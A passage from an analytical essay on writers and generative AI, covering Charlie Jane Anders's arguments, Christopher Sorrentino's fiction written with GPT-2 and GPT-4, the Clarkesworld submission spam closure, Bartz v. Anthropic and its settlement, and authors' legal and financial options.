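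Anders sees the same urge to explain mystery away behind the push to automate writing. She wrote that making up a story is "the closest most humans can come to doing actual magic," because even a writer with a thorough outline will stumble on things that seem to come from the characters themselves.

This account of the companies' motives rests on an analogy, without evidence. It also treats automating storytelling as explaining it. Nobody enters the rules of storytelling into a language model, and a good story from one would leave storytelling about as mysterious as before. Her view that the best parts of a story are ones the writer never planned is also in some tension with her 2024 argument that art needs intention. She could reconcile the two by saying that a writer recognizes which surprises belong in the story and takes responsibility for keeping them, but that would make it less clear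 why the surprises have to come from the writer's own head.

### A novelist who uses the software

Christopher Sorrentino, who has written seven books, uses text generators to bring surprises into his fiction. In *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, published in The Yale Review, he describes two failed novels that were professional but "stale and cautious." He started having fun again when he experimented with text generators, and he often prefers primitive ones because they go wrong in interesting ways. While he was working on "Housewife Studies," a story about a company town where husbands control their wives, the old model GPT-2 produced a line of dialogue about someone called Lance, whom Sorrentino hadn't invented. He kept prompting until he learned more, then developed Lance into an absent figure who affects at least four other characters.

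Sorrentino's method takes time. The finished story is about 20 pages long, and the transcript of his exchanges with GPT-2 runs to more than 80. For another story, GPT-4 produced about 20 versions of a family sitting down to a holiday meal, and Sorrentino chose eight and revised them line by line. He rejects the suggestion that he has settled on a design and "merely outsourced the execution to a machine." But he quotes the artist Sol LeWitt, whose assistants carried out his wall drawings from written instructions: "The idea becomes the machine that makes the art." That is close to the attitude Anders attacked in Wang, although LeWitt had no commercial interest in chatbots.

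Anders's argument from intention applies to someone who types in a premise and publishes whatever comes out, but not to Sorrentino, who chose what to keep and reworked the sentences. His experience does count against her later verdict that the technology can't meaningfully supplement people, because he had been stuck for years and the software helped him write work he values. This is one writer's judgment of his own stories, though, and he admits that familiar standards are hard to apply to them. He also says the approach may suit artificial, fragmentary fiction, which he favors, better than other kinds.

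Anders's argument about practice, which she made to Mohanraj, is a better reply. Mohanraj doubted that every novelist needs to write a good fight scene, and compared borrowing one from ChatGPT to an artist's use of a reference image. Anders answered that writing fight scenes makes a person better at all scenes, including ones where people drink tea and talk about gardening. Sorrentino had written unaided for decades before he began choosing among a machine's sentences, so his success doesn't show that a beginner could learn to choose well without that practice.

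## What has happened to writers: magazine submissions, training on books and ways to protect work

Anders got much of her practice by writing for magazines that read stories from unknown writers. In 2025, she told Kat Kourbeti, the podcast editor of *Strange Horizons*, that when the magazine started, it was one of the few professional online magazines that would consider such stories. It published her in January 2002, after a lot of back-and-forth with an editor. She called that kind of feedback "worth its weight in gold." The editors seemed to reject more of her stories after accepting one. Answering listeners' questions in 2024 in *Episode 158* of her podcast with Newitz, she recalled counting about 700 rejections for her fiction alone.

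A career like this depends on editors having time to read writers they have never heard of, and in early 2023 machine-written stories began to take up that time. No statement by Anders about this has turned up.

### The Clarkesworld closure

The best figures come from Clarkesworld, a science fiction and fantasy magazine edited by Neil Clarke. In *A Concerning Trend*, a short note on Clarke's blog post of the same name, Willison (2023) notes that the magazine pays 12 cents a word for stories of 1,000 to 22,000 words. A 5,000-word story earns $600, which is good pay for short fiction, especially for someone who spends only a few minutes generating the story with a chatbot.

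Clarke noticed that the spam hit magazines that paid well and were "always open" to submissions much harder than those that paid less or took stories only at certain times of year. He blamed websites and channels that promote "write for money" schemes, which tend to send people to magazines that are always open. The Asimov's editorial *Chat GPT and Me* (2024) also traces the senders to online advice on making money, and says most of them had probably never heard of science fiction magazines before. *AI Is Fueling a Science Fiction Scam That Hurts Publishers* (Burke, 2024) includes "some of the scammers" among the people the scam hurts.

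The fake submissions Clarkesworld received before ChatGPT were almost all plagiarism, according to PC Gamer's *Major sci-fi magazine halts submissions due to flood of stories*. People first put their own names on other writers' stories, and later ran the stories through programs that reworded them. Clarke found such cases easy to spot and rare enough to be a minor nuisance. The numbers jumped at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. By mid-February 2023, the magazine had banned the senders of 38% of that month's submissions.

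More than 50 machine-written stories arrived before noon on February 20, and Clarke closed submissions. He told Kotaku (2023) that the alternative was to "play whack-a-mole all day." When he closed submissions, the magazine had received about 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month, so about 42% were machine-written.

These are good records of the burden on one magazine, but Clarke could count only the stories he recognized as machine-written. He sensibly didn't explain in public how he recognized them, since that would have helped the spammers. The verdict in Asimov's that no human submission had ever been as badly written or as dull as the ChatGPT stories is also based only on stories recognized as machine-written. An editor who spots machine writing by its badness will miss the better examples, and readers in blind tests have since failed to tell human and AI stories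 apart.

Clarke called the available detection tools "prone to false negatives and positives," according to *Sci-fi magazine Clarkesworld flooded with AI-generated work* (2024). If a tool wrongly flagged 5% of human stories and missed 10% of machine-written ones, then with February's numbers it would have flagged 35 human stories and let through 50 machine-written ones in under three weeks. Because the magazine bans people who send in generated work, a false positive could shut a beginner out of a good market for years.

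Fine-tuning can also make AI writing harder to detect. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, a detection program missed nearly all the passages written by a model fine-tuned on one author's books. Few spammers would go to that much trouble, but detection tools are least reliable against those who do.

### What it cost new writers

In his post *A Concerning Trend* (2023), Clarke predicted that replies to writers would get slower, and he worried about editors who give feedback on the stories they reject. A report from The Verge, quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2023), warned that the spam could crowd out real stories by newer writers. Established authors are at less risk because editors who know their names will look for their stories among the submissions.

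The available defenses also hurt mainly beginners. A magazine could open for only a few weeks a year, but then everyone would have fewer chances to submit. It could pay less to deter spammers, but real contributors would also earn less. It could accept stories only from people it has published before, which would have kept Anders out in 2002. It could charge a small reading fee, but even at $3 a story, Anders's 700 rejections would have cost her $2,100.

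Clarke also wrote that this was "not the death of short fiction," and he was right. *Clarkesworld* reopened in March 2023, and *Strange Horizons* was still publishing weekly issues in February 2026. But the editorial in *Asimov's*, published a year after the closure, and Burke's article, published eight months later, both still treated the spam as a current problem. No one knows how many new writers gave up or never got a reply, because the magazines counted only the stories they received.

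### How books reached the models

No statement by Anders on training without a license has turned up either. When Newitz described the lawsuits over training in the September 2023 episode of Our Opinions Are Correct, Anders responded by talking about originality. Newitz said the plaintiffs were accusing AI companies of stealing their ideas. Copyright protects the particular way someone expresses ideas, not the ideas themselves, so the stronger legal complaint is that the companies copied whole books.

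Books are attractive training material because they are long and edited, and predicting the next word well requires keeping track of people and events over many pages. The cheapest way to get a lot of them was to download collections that other people had copied illegally. One of these was Books3, a set of plain-text books. Others came from shadow libraries such as Library Genesis (LibGen), which are websites that distribute books without permission.

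According to a court ruling that Willison quotes, Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann downloaded Books3 in January or February 2021, knowing that its 196,640 books were pirated. In June 2021 he downloaded at least five million copies from LibGen, and in July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror, a similar site. Meta used Books3 too, listing it among the training data for its first LLaMA model.

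Most authors learned about this from *The Atlantic*. Unpublished's *My Book Was Stolen by an AI Company* describes how the magazine extracted the books' identification numbers from Books3, matched 183,000 of them to authors and published a searchable index in 2023. The magazine did the same for LibGen in March 2025. Many authors posted what they found in the indexes. A match shows that a book was in the pirate collection, but it doesn't prove that a particular company trained a particular model on it. Anthropic, for instance, kept its downloads in a general research library and used only some of them for training.

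### Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic. Anthropic's defense was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the work's market.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought and to train models on its digital library, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025). He also ruled that downloading pirated copies was not fair use, and that part of the case would go to trial. The writers hadn't claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books, which made the training easier to defend.

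On July 17 he let the three plaintiffs represent the owners of other books that Anthropic had taken from the two shadow libraries. US law allows damages of at least $750 for each infringed work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 500,000 books, damages could range from $375 million to $75 billion.

Willison (2025), in *Anthropic to pay $1.5 billion to authors in landmark AI settlement*, reports that Anthropic agreed to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic* for at least $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 per book. Alsup gave the agreement preliminary approval later in September. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, lawyers are expected to receive a quarter of the money, which would leave about $2,250 per book. An author who splits that evenly with a publisher would get about $1,125.

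Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies, but the settlement covered only about half a million works. Some of the copies were duplicates. To qualify, a book also needed a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. These requirements excluded many foreign and self-published authors. Books3 wasn't part of the class, so authors whose books appeared only there received nothing from the settlement.

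Lit Hub's *On Feeling Left Out of the Anthropic Settlement* is by one of the excluded authors. A Macmillan imprint published the author's book in March 2022, and the author found it in *The Atlantic*'s LibGen index. One possible reason for the exclusion is that Anthropic copied LibGen in June 2021, nine months before the book came out. The index must therefore reflect a later version of the site. Anthropic could still have copied the book from the other library in July 2022, but the index can't show that.

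The settlement is a large payment for piracy, not for training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys one copy of a novel, scans it and trains on it owes the author nothing beyond the price of the book. This falls far short of the consent, credit and fair pay that more than 15,000 writers and supporters called for when they signed the Authors Guild's (2023) open letter to AI companies.

Courts could still rule for authors. Alsup was a trial judge, so his ruling doesn't bind other courts. Two days later Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, ruled for Meta in a similar case because the authors had argued it badly. But he thought training would often be illegal if it let a company flood the market with competing books. If people would buy AI imitations like those in the fine-tuning experiment instead of the originals, authors would have good evidence of market harm.

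### Contracts, registration and notices

Of the three main legal tools writers have, copyright registration is the most useful after Bartz. An American author has to register a copyright before suing over it. An author who registers too late can usually recover only actual losses, which are very hard to prove when the infringing copy is one of seven million. In Bartz, timely registration decided whether many authors got anything. Registration costs little compared with a $3,000 payment, so it makes obvious sense for a novel, but the fee and paperwork are harder to justify for a short story that earns $120.

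A contract can forbid AI training outright, which copyright may not do. An author can have a publisher promise not to license a book to AI companies without permission, or not to use a synthetic voice for the audiobook. If the publisher breaks the promise, the author can sue. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so such a clause would not have stopped Mann from downloading the book from LibGen.

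Writers need bargaining power to get contract protections against AI. Veltman (2025), in *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI*, reported on a letter in which more than 70 authors asked the big American publishers never to release books created by machines. The full text, published by Lit Hub as *Against AI*, also asks them to hire only human narrators and not to turn copy editors into monitors of an AI's work. Anders is not among the names printed with it. The signatories say that their future contracts will reflect these beliefs "to every extent possible." Colleen Hoover or R.F. Kuang may be able to secure many of these terms, but a first-time novelist with one offer can't insist on much.

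The letter also has a gap, because most of its demands concern AI "built on the stolen work" of authors and artists. A publisher could accept those demands and still use a model whose developer had paid for all of its training data. The demand not to replace employees with AI, however, applies no matter how the model was trained.

Screenwriters gained bargaining power by negotiating together. In the September 2023 episode, Newitz explained why the Writers Guild, then on strike, didn't want AI credited as an author. Writers move up the pay scale by earning credits, so giving a credit to AI costs a writer money. The agreement that ended the strike later that month bars studios from treating AI output as a writer's work when they assign credit. Novelists have no such union contract, and each negotiates alone or through an agent.

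No-training notices are the weakest of the three tools, at least in the United States. These are lines on a copyright page that forbid using the book to train AI. Fair use doesn't require permission, so if training is fair use, a notice can't prohibit it. A notice may still help to show that a company knew the author objected. It counts for more in the European Union, where rights holders can opt their work out of commercial data mining. For anything online, though, the opt-out has to be in a form that software can read, so a notice printed in a paperback may not be enough.

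### Readers and income

Anders's advice to writers is more about readers and editors than the law. In the September 2023 episode, she said that creative people "have been getting squeezed for a long time now," even before AI. The Authors Guild's survey of 2022 income, nearly all of it earned before ChatGPT came out, found that the median author earned $2,000 from books that year and the median full-time author $10,000. These figures support her point in that pay was already low, but they don't show that it was falling.

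More recent surveys suggest that AI is adding to the pressure. In November 2025, University of Cambridge researchers published a survey of 258 British novelists, of whom 39% said generative AI had already reduced their income. The figure relies on the novelists' own explanation of their earnings, and those who had lost money may have been more likely to respond. The survey is still more direct evidence of financial harm than the magazines' spam counts.

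The same survey found that a third of the novelists used AI, mostly for tasks such as looking things up. When BookBub, a book marketing company, surveyed more than 1,200 authors in 2025, about 45% said they were using it. BookBub's customers include many self-published authors, who do their own marketing and so have more uses for AI. Neither sample represents all writers, but both make it unlikely that Anders's circle, where hardly anybody used generative AI in June 2025, was typical of the profession.

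In the 2024 advice episode, Anders told new freelancers to start a newsletter, because editors want to know whether someone can write something cogent, "not like just a weird chat GPT barf," regularly and on deadline. She acknowledged that this wouldn't be easy, since many experienced journalists had recently lost their jobs. Newitz added that there is no shame in a day job.

The first half of her reasoning is weaker now than it was in 2024. A chatbot can now produce cogent copy every week without missing a deadline, so a run of competent posts proves less about the person behind it. Her other reason is better. She said that with a newsletter or a podcast "people will start to know who you are," and a writer would not easily lose that recognition to a machine. This reason also fits the experiments in which people gave lower ratings to writing they believed came from AI.

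In the *Our Opinions Are Correct* episode "Robots! Witches! Annalee and Charlie Jane talk about their new books", Anders urged listeners to pre-order books because shops were ordering fewer copies and a book without early orders "may just slip through the cracks." She offered people who pre-ordered *Lessons in Magic and Disaster* a large part of an unfinished sequel to *All the Birds in the Sky*. Such an offer only works for an author whose readers already want the next book, so it doesn't help beginners.

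In June 2025, Anders described her personal habits with technology, which she didn't present as a defense against AI. She had left the newsletter service Substack a few years earlier and was trying to move off Google's services. She allows almost no apps on her phone and cancels subscriptions as soon as she signs up, so they won't renew. She called this "harm reduction." These habits don't keep her writing out of training data, because her newsletter is on the open web, where any company's software can copy it.

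Anders stays on social media because she needs it to promote her work, which she calls a "devil's bargain," but it doesn't work very well. In the advice episode, she described announcing a new book so often that she was sure everyone was sick of hearing about it. Three months after it came out, a devoted fan told her they had no idea it existed.
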